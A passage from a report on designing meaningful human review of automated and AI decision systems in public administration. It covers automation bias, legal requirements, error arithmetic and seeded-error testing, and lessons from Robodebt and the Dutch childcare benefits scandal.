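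Allegheny is a serious exception to Green's first claim, and he acknowledges it in a single sentence. The case also suggests that the claim is likely to hold when reviewers see only the model's inputs and score, because they must then do the model's task better than the model does. Reviewers with a separate source of information can notice when it conflicts with the score. The American résumé screeners had no such source. The Polish clerks had interviewed each person, but they rarely had the time or security to act on what they learned.

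Green's second claim holds up better against this evidence. Even in Allegheny, staff could correct individual scores but could not decide which records the county used in the model. Managers learned how the fault had affected decisions only because researchers analysed it. An agency that presents its staff as the main safeguard still leaves them answerable for choices they did not make.

### Spotting false statements in fluent text

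Unlike a risk score, which a reviewer can compare with a case, a hallucination appears in a well-written paragraph, and the writing itself can make people more confident. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers and asked how likely each was to be right. Participants generally overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

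*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a model that was sometimes wrong. Participants relied more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong, when it explained them. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also supplied sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself.

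This supports putting links beneath an assistant's answers, as GOV.UK Chat does, but the links help only if the sources are real and easy to read. The fictitious references that passed official review in South Africa probably made the draft policy look better supported, because nobody opened them.

Warnings also appear to help to some extent. Mahjabin Nahar and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, gave 419 people genuine answers and answers with minor or major hallucinations. Participants rated the genuine answers as the most truthful and the major hallucinations as the least, so small errors were harder to notice than large ones. In an official letter, however, a small error such as a wrong date can do great harm. A warning improved detection without making participants significantly more suspicious of genuine answers, as general scepticism would. But the experiment was short,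 and it did not test whether a warning still works when people see it every day for a year.

Legal work is a more realistic test because the user has to produce a finished document. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to complete legal tasks with a general reasoning model, with a specialised tool that retrieved legal sources, or without AI. Both tools made the students more productive. Students using the general model left some of its hallucinations in their work, while work done with the specialised tool contained about as many false statements as work done without AI. Better source material seems to have protected the students more than their legal training did. Newer models make fewer errors than those tested, but readers may find it harder to stay alert to rarer errors.

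These experiments mostly concern false statements visible on the page, so they provide little evidence about whether a social worker would notice omissions like those in the London care summaries.

### Which findings carry over to an office

People followed the recommendation about 55% of the time in the European experiment, and Polish clerks did so about 99% of the time. An authority that used either figure to predict its own staff's behaviour could be badly wrong, because how much a recommendation influences staff depends on the task, the time available, what they gain or lose by disagreeing, and how often the system errs.

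Laboratory experiments probably understate some of the pressures on officials. A participant makes 4 or 12 choices, while a caseworker may see thousands of mostly correct recommendations and gradually stop looking for the wrong ones. Participants also do not have to explain to a manager why they rejected the advice. On the other hand, officials may know their field well, meet the person concerned and feel responsible for the result. The civil servants in the third Dutch experiment behaved better than the public had in the second, so results from online volunteers should not be treated as a measure of how professional staff behave.

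The finding that people misjudge how much they rely on AI is more likely to hold in other settings. It appeared among European professionals and American volunteers, in experiments with very different results. An agency should therefore give little weight to a staff survey in which reviewers say they always form their own view. It can learn more by comparing decisions made with and without the system's advice, as the Wisconsin trial did, and by checking whether reviewers override the system more readily for some groups than for others.

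## Arranging human review so that it catches errors

How well reviewers perform depends heavily on their working conditions, most of which the authority controls. It can therefore design the review as carefully as the AI system, and judge the review by how many wrong decisions remain afterwards. The law sets minimum conditions for human review but doesn't limit how many wrong decisions may remain.

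### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The article provides for human intervention but "offers scant detail" on how it should work, as Baldini notes in *Human oversight in Automated Decision-Making*, an outline of a doctoral thesis.

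In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign every decision. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a low score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, and a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

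By the same reasoning, a benefits agency whose officials nearly always follow a risk score may be making automated decisions, even if an official signs each letter. A high rate of agreement alone does not prove this, but the agency needs records of what its officials considered if it is to show that the decisions are not automated.

In advice to the Dutch government, the country's data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) accepted that public bodies do not need a specific law to use automated risk selection when choosing whom to investigate, if a person then meaningfully assesses each selected case. These bodies must also examine and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, and reassess it periodically.

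The same authority fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint. Uber has appealed, and Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report, quotes the company as saying that its policies include human reviews. Because the decision concerns missing review, SCHUFA is the better guide for an agency whose officials look at cases but rarely depart from the score.

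Article 14 of the AI Act, which will apply to most high-risk public systems from December 2027, is more detailed. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
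- stop the system safely

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police and border authorities if it treats this requirement as disproportionate.

A system could meet all these requirements and still have reviewers who never override it, because knowing about automation bias does not stop people from showing it. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue in *Better together?* that the Act only partly turns the aim of fairness into workable duties. One gap they identify is that the Act lacks provisions on how organisations should arrange oversight.

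### What British law requires

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Authorities may now make many significant decisions without such involvement, provided they inform the person and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records, so a solely automated decision on a disability benefit would usually need explicit consent or a legal basis with a substantial public interest.

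Under this arrangement, a person may see a case only after the claimant complains, which helps only claimants who know they can complain. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a Dutch survey in which almost 40% of people did not know they could have a person step in. The EU may also loosen its rules. PPC Land reports that a November 2025 European Commission proposal would change Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions for automated decisions.

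Under draft guidance in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), human involvement is meaningful only if the reviewer assesses the case while the outcome can still change, has the power to change it, understands the system's limits and considers the relevant data. These requirements apply to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough, and the authority should record what the reviewer did. The final version was due later in 2026, according to the law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment*. Ministers can also define meaningful involvement by regulation.

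### When review reduces errors

Review can meet all these legal conditions and still make decisions worse. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of the wrong ones, leaving 30 errors. They also overturn 5% of the 950 right ones, which adds about 48 errors. The total rises from 50 to about 78.

As in the previous section, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those that reviewers correct and *r* the share of sound ones they overturn. Then:

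error rate after review = *e* × (1 − *c*) + *r* × (1 − *e*)

Review helps if this is less than *e*. Subtracting *e* from both sides gives the earlier condition, *c* × *e* > *r* × (1 − *e*), which rearranges to:

*e* > *r* ÷ (*c* + *r*)

These reviewers improve a system only if it is wrong more than about 11% of the time (0.05 ÷ 0.45). They would improve one that is wrong 15% of the time, but this one is wrong only 5% of the time, so they make it worse.

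Sound recommendations greatly outnumber wrong ones, so reducing mistaken overrides can help more than catching additional errors. If reviewers corrected 80% of wrong recommendations instead of 40%, about 58 errors would remain. If they instead halved their mistaken overrides to 2.5%, about 54 would remain. To reduce mistaken overrides, a manager could require reviewers to point to a specific fact in the file before overturning a recommendation.

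These reviewers create about 2.4 errors for each one they correct. Their work is still worthwhile if an uncorrected error does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a mistaken override. That could be true if the system's errors stop people's rent money, while a mistaken override causes only a small overpayment.

### Designing the reviewer's job

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns much of the advice on review into practical measures, such as choosing reviewers who know the subject, training them on the system's known failures and regularly testing how well they decide without the system's help. These tests also show whether staff are losing the skill they need to disagree with it. Ideally, the reviewer also has information that the system lacks, such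 as an interview with the claimant.

Seeing an AI's recommendation first can influence a reviewer's judgment. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. A caseworker could instead read the file and record a provisional decision with a reason before seeing the recommendation. This takes longer, but it creates a record of decisions made before and after seeing the recommendation. Managers can use the record to check whether the recommendations improve decisions, and a court can use it to judge how strongly officials relied on them.

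The EDPS checklist recommends showing reviewers a confidence score, whereas the Department for Work and Pensions hides its model's score from caseworkers. Hiding the score protects the reviewer's independence but withholds information that could help if the model is accurate. Showing the score after the reviewer has made a provisional decision preserves most of both benefits. If the score is used only to choose which files to check, the reviewer may never need to see it.

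Staffing determines how long reviewers can spend on each case, so managers should calculate this time before launch. If two reviewers have 60 hours a week between them for 1,000 cases, they can spend 3.6 minutes on each. If a proper reading takes 12 minutes, the authority needs 200 hours of reviewer time a week. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review, and breaks after distressing cases.

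Reviewers need the power, in practice as well as on paper, to change individual results and to halt the whole system if they suspect a wider fault, without risking punishment. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower results than their teachers had predicted. According to the 2025 EDPS paper, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Tired staff will also tend to accept a system's results if overriding them requires a written explanation and accepting them takes one click. Asking for a short reason in both cases removes that incentive.

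A second reader can help or harm, depending on how the authority combines the two opinions. Suppose two reviewers, each as good as those in the worked example, judge the 1,000 cases independently:

| Rule | Wrong recommendations corrected | Sound ones overturned | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| One reviewer decides | 20 | 48 | 78 |
| Either reviewer can overturn | 32 | 93 | 111 |
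| Both must agree to overturn | 8 | 2 | 44 |

Requiring agreement is the only one of these rules that reduces the total, but it leaves 42 of the original errors in place. If those errors are serious, the authority could send disagreements to a senior official, as the EDPS checklist suggests. That official would receive about 114 cases, including 24 wrong recommendations. The figures assume that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Two colleagues with the same training and the same incomplete file will often miss the same thing, so a second reader usually helps less than calculated here.

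### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Reviewers could spend their time on the cases where the system is most likely to be wrong. Suppose 200 cases in the worked example are uncertain and contain 30 of the 50 errors. If staff review only those 200, with the same skill as before, they correct 12 errors and create about 9. The total number of errors falls to about 47, and staff do a fifth of the work.

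The authority cannot rely on the system to hand over difficult cases by itself. The 2025 EDPS paper warns that a system may detect high uncertainty and still continue, unless its designers build in a rule for passing the case to a person. In a welfare system, such a rule could apply when a claimant's income records conflict or their hardship is undocumented.

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways to handle uncertain predictions. Under selective abstention, the software withholds the prediction and the official decides without it. Under selective friction, the official sees the prediction with a yellow warning flag. Both methods can measure uncertainty by the entropy of *p*, the model's estimated probability that, say, a claim is fraudulent:

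entropy = −*p* × log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) × log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 0.5. If the authority sets the limit at 0.8, the software withholds or flags every prediction with a probability between about 0.24 and 0.76.

Using the same uncertainty limit to send cases to manual review can still burden one group more than another. Models tend to be less certain about groups with few examples in their training data. Suppose a model is uncertain about 10% of 9,000 claimants born in the country and 30% of 1,000 born abroad. If manual review adds three weeks, claimants born abroad are three times as likely to face that delay. Their claims are also more likely to depend on the judgement of whichever official gets the file. The measured uncertainty may also be wrong, because a model's probabilities can be accurate for the whole population but inaccurate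 for a small group.

Sargeant and colleagues argue that friction is easier to defend under Britain's Equality Act because the official still has the prediction. They do not claim that it improves decisions, since people often misread information about uncertainty. A flag could also make an official suspicious of the claimant instead of the prediction. An authority that uses either method should compare flag rates, waiting times and final errors between groups, and keep paying claimants while they wait.

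Selective review also creates a legal difficulty, because 800 decisions in the worked example would have no meaningful human involvement. British law may allow this with safeguards, but in the EU the authority would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. The authority could instead have officials read every file and spend more time on the uncertain ones, but it would lose much of the saving.

### Measuring detection with seeded errors

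Managers often judge review by how often staff override the system, because the software records this automatically. In the worked example, reviewers overrode 68 recommendations, or 6.8%. Two other imaginary teams have the same override rate and very different results:

| Team | Errors corrected | Sound recommendations overturned | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 45 | 23 | 28 |
| Worked example | 20 | 48 | 78 |
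| Overrides at random | 3 | 65 | 112 |

The EDPS checklist lists the error detection rate and the override frequency as separate measures. Asking staff is no substitute for measuring either. In a survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but those answers do not show how many errors the checks caught.

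An authority can measure how often reviewers catch errors by adding cases with known errors to the normal queue. Suppose it adds 60 wrong recommendations over several months, and reviewers catch 24. The estimated detection rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points (28% to 52%). In the worked example, reviewers might correct as few as 14 of the 50 errors or as many as 26. Halving the margin of error would require about 240 added errors in total.

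The authority also needs to know how often reviewers overturn sound advice, so its test should include cases that specialists have confirmed as correct. If reviewers overturn 15 of 300 such cases, the rate is 5%, give or take about 2.5 percentage points. For review to help in the worked example, that rate would have to be below about 2.1%, or about 2.7% if reviewers really catch 52% of errors. This result would be fairly strong evidence that the review does more harm than good.

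Errors planted to test reviewers are useful only if they resemble real ones. Obvious mistakes, such as a claimant aged 212, would make reviewers seem better at catching errors than they are. Staff can adapt errors from past appeals and complaints, and include several kinds of error and claimant. They should keep test cases rare, since reviewers who find errors every hour will be more alert than usual. The cases must be fictional or closed, and the software must stop any decision on them from reaching a real person. Reviewers should know that the tests happen, but not which cases are tests, and managers should use the results to improve the review, not to punish individuals.

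Seeding measures only errors that somebody thought to include. The EDPS checklist therefore also recommends auditing a sample of real decisions, for example 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. If auditors look only at overrides, they will miss the errors that reviewers accepted.

### Matching the reviewer to the harm

A caseworker with the source file can catch a hallucination but usually can't catch bias, because bias shows up only when someone compares many cases. An analyst with results for thousands of people has to look for bias, and needs the authority to have the model changed or stopped. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, a letter to the Dutch tax administration, calls for both human intervention in individual cases and periodic checks for discrimination.

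Detecting manipulation requires evidence from the people who used the assistant, because a transcript does not show whether someone later gave up a valid claim. The authority has to follow up with a sample of users, ask what they understood and check what they did next. Making the caseworker responsible for catching all three harms would leave bias and manipulation largely unchecked.

### When review costs more than the system saves

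Good review can use up the time the system was meant to save. Suppose a caseworker needs 30 minutes to decide a claim alone, but only 5 minutes to glance at a recommendation and approve it. For 1,000 claims, the apparent saving is about 417 hours. If the caseworker reads the file first and the whole review takes 20 minutes, the saving falls to 167 hours. A second reader for 200 uncertain cases takes 67 hours, and a full recheck of a 10% sample takes 50, which leaves 50 hours to cover the software, training and seeded tests.

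Supporters of automation can reply that, besides saving staff time, a system may shorten queues, make decisions more consistent or recover money. The ICO cites an estimate by the Department for Work and Pensions that algorithms for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. To judge a forecast like this, readers need to know whether it subtracts the cost of review and of the work that wrongly flagged claimants have to do.

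If proper review makes a system too expensive to run, cutting the review saves money only by leaving people to suffer the system's errors. The EDPS checklist treats a system that needs frequent intervention as unfit for use until its designers fix it. An authority in this position could limit the system to tasks where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, such as sorting incoming letters, or return to deciding cases without it.

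## Finding harm after launch and putting it right

Tests before launch and human reviewers both miss errors. A system that worked at launch can also fail months later because the official guidance, the software or the mix of claimants has changed. An authority therefore has to keep looking for harm as long as it uses the system.

### What to watch once a system is live

The simplest check is to repeat the pre-launch test on a random sample of real outputs. Suppose 3% of an assistant's answers contained a serious error before launch, and specialists now check 300 answers a month. If the error rate hasn't changed, they should expect to find about nine answers with serious errors. They would find 18 or more by chance less than 1% of the time, so if they do, they should look for a cause, such as an outdated page or a new version of the model.

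Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but many people never complain. Successful appeals are stronger evidence, because someone has re-examined the facts, but many people never appeal either. If an agency refuses 10,000 claims and 300 of the 500 people who appeal win, it knows of 300 wrong refusals. If only one in ten of the other 9,500 refusals was wrong, it has missed another 950. Staff should therefore reopen a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged. They should also keep comparing error rates between groups, since a gap can appear after launch.

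A risk-scoring model also needs a random control group, made up of cases that officials pick by chance, whatever their score, and check in the same way as flagged ones. Without this group, the authority learns only about the people it flagged.

Suppose a model flags 5,000 of 100,000 claims, and officials find overpayments in 1,000 of them, or 20%. They also check 2,000 claims chosen at random and find overpayments in 80, or 4% (give or take 0.9 percentage points). The overpayment rate is therefore five times as high among flagged claims as among random ones. There are probably about 4,000 overpayments in total, so the model catches about a quarter of them. If the random rate rises to 10% the next year and the flagged rate stays at 20%, the model is only twice as good as chance, which officials would miss if they checked only flagged claims.

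Random checks are a burden on the people checked, and 1,920 of those 2,000 people had been paid correctly. The authority should keep paying everyone during the check and use records it already holds where it can. Investigators should not know which cases were chosen at random, or they may search those files less thoroughly.

A gradual launch limits the damage while staff learn what to look for. According to the Public Law Project, Britain's benefits department, the DWP, admitted to Parliament that an early fraud model "did not work very well at first" and had needed a trial on a small group. The department promised to test new models the same way.

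### Robodebt

Monitoring is useful only if managers act on what it finds. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim back benefits. The scheme used a simple rule, not machine learning. The software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.

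Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage and the wrong one for someone who worked for part of the year. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other six months and truthfully reports no income. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every one of them. The table uses an invented benefit of A$550 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100:

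| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Assumed income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on the assumed income | Not claimed | A$100 |
| Alleged overpayment | None | A$450 |

She owes nothing, but the scheme would claim A$5,850 from her (13 × A$450). She could avoid the debt only by explaining the difference, perhaps with payslips from years earlier. If she did not, the government could take the money from later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account. A few test cases with irregular earnings would have exposed the fault. Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the first settlement, said it should have been "obvious" that many claimants lack a stable income, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021).

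Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. The most detailed recent account, by the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, draws on a Royal Commission that reported in 2023. In late 2014, government lawyers warned that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 mentioned that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to cabinet left out any mention of averaging and stated that no new law was needed. This proposal was the main part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

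A tribunal then rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the government continued the scheme. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it in early 2017. It found that the responsible minister, Alan Tudge, instead used information about claimants in the media in a way that discouraged criticism.

Claimants and volunteers collected people's stories online, journalists reported them, and legal aid lawyers brought test cases. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in court that a debt based on it was unlawful. By then the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

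The government agreed to refund the money in 2020, and a 2021 settlement added A$112 million. The Royal Commission later released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants used them to challenge the settlement, and in June 2026 Beach approved another A$475 million. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people have registered for a share. After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the challenge, that leaves an average of about A$3,500 each. Relatives can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to a family member's death and the death made them mentally ill.

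### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that pays much of the cost of childcare. From 2013 the tax administration used a risk-scoring model that learned from past cases to choose which applications officials would check by hand. For part of that time, the model took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Foreign nationals living legally in the country could qualify, so the agency could have checked their right to residence instead. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials doing the checks were not told why the model had given someone a high score.

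Some families became involved in the scandal through the model, and others because a fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of families who used a childminding agency it suspected. Most of the harm came from how officials then reclaimed money. If a parent who had received €12,000 could not prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own contribution, the benefits agency could reclaim the full €12,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Officials also labelled some parents as guilty of "intent or gross negligence", which usually barred them from repaying in instalments.

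The tests that officials now use to identify victims give an idea of the earlier practice. According to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the finance ministry to Parliament, they ask whether the agency:

- stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case
- demanded too wide a range of documents
- ran a "zero tolerance" investigation
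- failed to ask again when information was missing
- refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity

In March 2017 one of the agency's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, advised in a memo that the agency had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Managers shelved the memo. That August the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and also called for compensation. The wider scandal came out because the parents' lawyer Eva González Pérez, two members of Parliament, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws persisted. A parliamentary inquiry described an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021. Palmen is now the minister in charge of the compensation.

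By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 victims and spent about €6.9 billion on putting things right, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of answers to Parliament. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. About a third of the recognised victims, 14,805 parents, were missed by a quick first test and recognised only after the full assessment.

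Compensation for further losses has been much slower. Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen* (2026) reported on 2 December that about 16,000 parents were still waiting for a decision. The Council of State has suspended until June 2027 the penalties the agency would normally owe for such delays, because they had not sped up its decisions. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen* (2026), one of the main routes handles about 300 claims a month and needs to reach 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target.

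The harm to children is still in dispute. A court in The Hague has held the state liable for harm to one victim's children, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a parliamentary question by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026). But EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that a promised review of the files of children taken into care is not going ahead for now.

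### Who finds the harm

In both scandals, government lawyers identified the problem years before the public understood it. Each way of discovering harm has a different weakness:

| Route | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Full access from the start | Managers can bury the findings |
| National audit office | A legal right to see records across government | Examines few systems and usually cannot stop them |
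| Regulator | Can order changes and often impose fines | Often acts years after the harm |
| Public register | Tells outsiders that a system exists | The authority writes its own entries |
| Information request | Can obtain unpublished documents | The authority may refuse or black out passages |
| Journalists | Can connect scattered cases | Depend on leaks and on people willing to talk |
| Courts | Can compel disclosure and bind the government | Slow, and someone has to sue |

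Internal auditors could be harder to ignore if they reported to people outside the programme and copied their findings to the national audit office. In 2022 the Dutch audit office, the Court of Audit, used its full access as an outside body to examine nine government algorithms, and found that six failed to meet its basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked their crime prediction system for bias. The great advantage of such an audit over a lawsuit is that it does not depend on a victim coming forward.

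Regulators and courts have more power but usually need a case before they can act. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021, long after most of the damage was done. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, each tribunal ruling settled one person's debt, so the government could lose repeatedly without changing the scheme. Officials can also mislead an outside watchdog. Beach notes the Royal Commission's finding that officials used deception to obtain an ombudsman's report on Robodebt.

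Information requests work best alongside a threat of legal action. The Public Law Project used a request to obtain DWP's unpublished bias analysis, and also sent the department a letter setting out eight possible grounds for a court challenge.

### What registers leave out

Public algorithm registers should let people find a system before it harms them, but many systems are missing. The Dutch Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across 70 government organisations in 2024 and found only 5% of them in the national register. In Britain, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the government's register had held 33 records in January. The Department for Work and Pensions had used its advances model for more than three years before the model's record appeared.

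Entries can also omit the information readers most need. Amsterdam stopped its Smart Check pilot in 2023, and staff last edited the model's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register in September 2025. The entry gives an end date but not the pilot's results or the reason the project ended. It still describes the pilot in the present tense and includes a promise of close monitoring. A council considering a similar model could conclude from the entry that the idea had worked.

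A useful entry would give the number of people the system affects, its latest error rates by group, the number of successful appeals and the date of the last check. If an authority withdraws a system, it should keep the entry and add the reason. Some details of a fraud model could help people evade it, but error rates and appeal results rarely would.

### Supplier contracts and incident reports

An authority cannot investigate a system if the supplier controls the evidence. The school district in Houston, Texas, used a private company's software to score teachers and considered dismissing those with low scores. The company treated its method as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check the scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial, and the district settled.

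Contracts should therefore give the authority, its auditors and the courts access to inputs, outputs, model versions and test results. They should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, and to help trace affected people even after the contract ends. A supplier can show any legitimate secrets to an auditor in confidence. Mackenzie-Gray Scott also proposes periodic audits and procurement rules that stop authorities from becoming dependent on one supplier. Authorities have the most bargaining power before they sign, because replacing a system later can cost more than tolerating its faults.

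Incident reporting helps other authorities find the same fault. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the national regulator within 15 days of learning of it, or 10 days if someone has died. Authorities that use the system must alert the supplier. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination could count. The duty will have little effect on most of the public systems discussed earlier until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

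Robodebt would probably not have been covered by this duty, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A public body's own reporting rules should cover any automated system that affects people's rights, however simple. Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents, and Mackenzie-Gray Scott wants to make reporting mandatory.

### Putting it right

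The first step is to stop the system or restrict it until the harm ends, even before staff understand the cause. If shutting it down would delay payments to everyone, the authority can keep paying and suspend only the harmful actions, such as debt collection. Amsterdam ended its pilot within months, whereas Robodebt continued for more than two and a half years after its faults became clear.

Staff must then preserve the model and its settings, the data, the scores, the letters and the internal advice. They should switch off routine deletion the same day. Poor records can lead to too much compensation or too little. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie* (2026), the newspaper *NRC* reported in June 2026 that the Dutch state had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. The Ministerie van Financiën rejects that figure, arguing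 that the postal records show only that the agency sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied. Only reassessing every parent could settle the question, and the government has ruled that out because of the distress and delay it would cause.

Next, the authority has to find everyone affected, including people who paid without complaining, have left the country or have died. Staff can search for every decision that used a faulty rule, but if a model was biased, they may need to recheck all the cases it flagged, because no single variable identifies the wrong ones.

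The authority should reopen those decisions itself, because many people who need a remedy will miss a deadline or distrust a letter from the agency that harmed them. Australia's second settlement required people to register. Even if all 125,000 who did are eligible, they are only 29% of those wrongly pursued. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

Repayment can start with the money the authority took, plus interest, since its own records usually show the amount. Other losses, such as a home or a job, take longer to prove. Under Australia's robodebt settlement, eligible people can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which could pay much more. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives October 2026 to March 2027 for the fixed payments and mid-2028 for the start of the individually assessed ones. The payments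 do not count as income for people on benefits, but any money saved from them may count as an asset, which could reduce someone's benefit.

A fixed sum is quick and spares people from proving their suffering, but it overpays some and underpays others. It works best as a first payment that leaves people free to claim more. The authority has to hire enough staff before it promises a date. By the end of 2025, Dutch judges had set the compensation agency 17,937 deadlines, and it had missed 14,083 of them, according to the Tweede Kamer answers.

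Finally, the authority should write to each person explaining what went wrong, what it has changed and how to challenge the new decision. It must also remove false debts and fraud labels from its files and tell everyone who received them that they were wrong, or another agency may act on the same mistake. The public account should give the cause, the number of people affected, who knew and when, and how many people are still waiting for payment.
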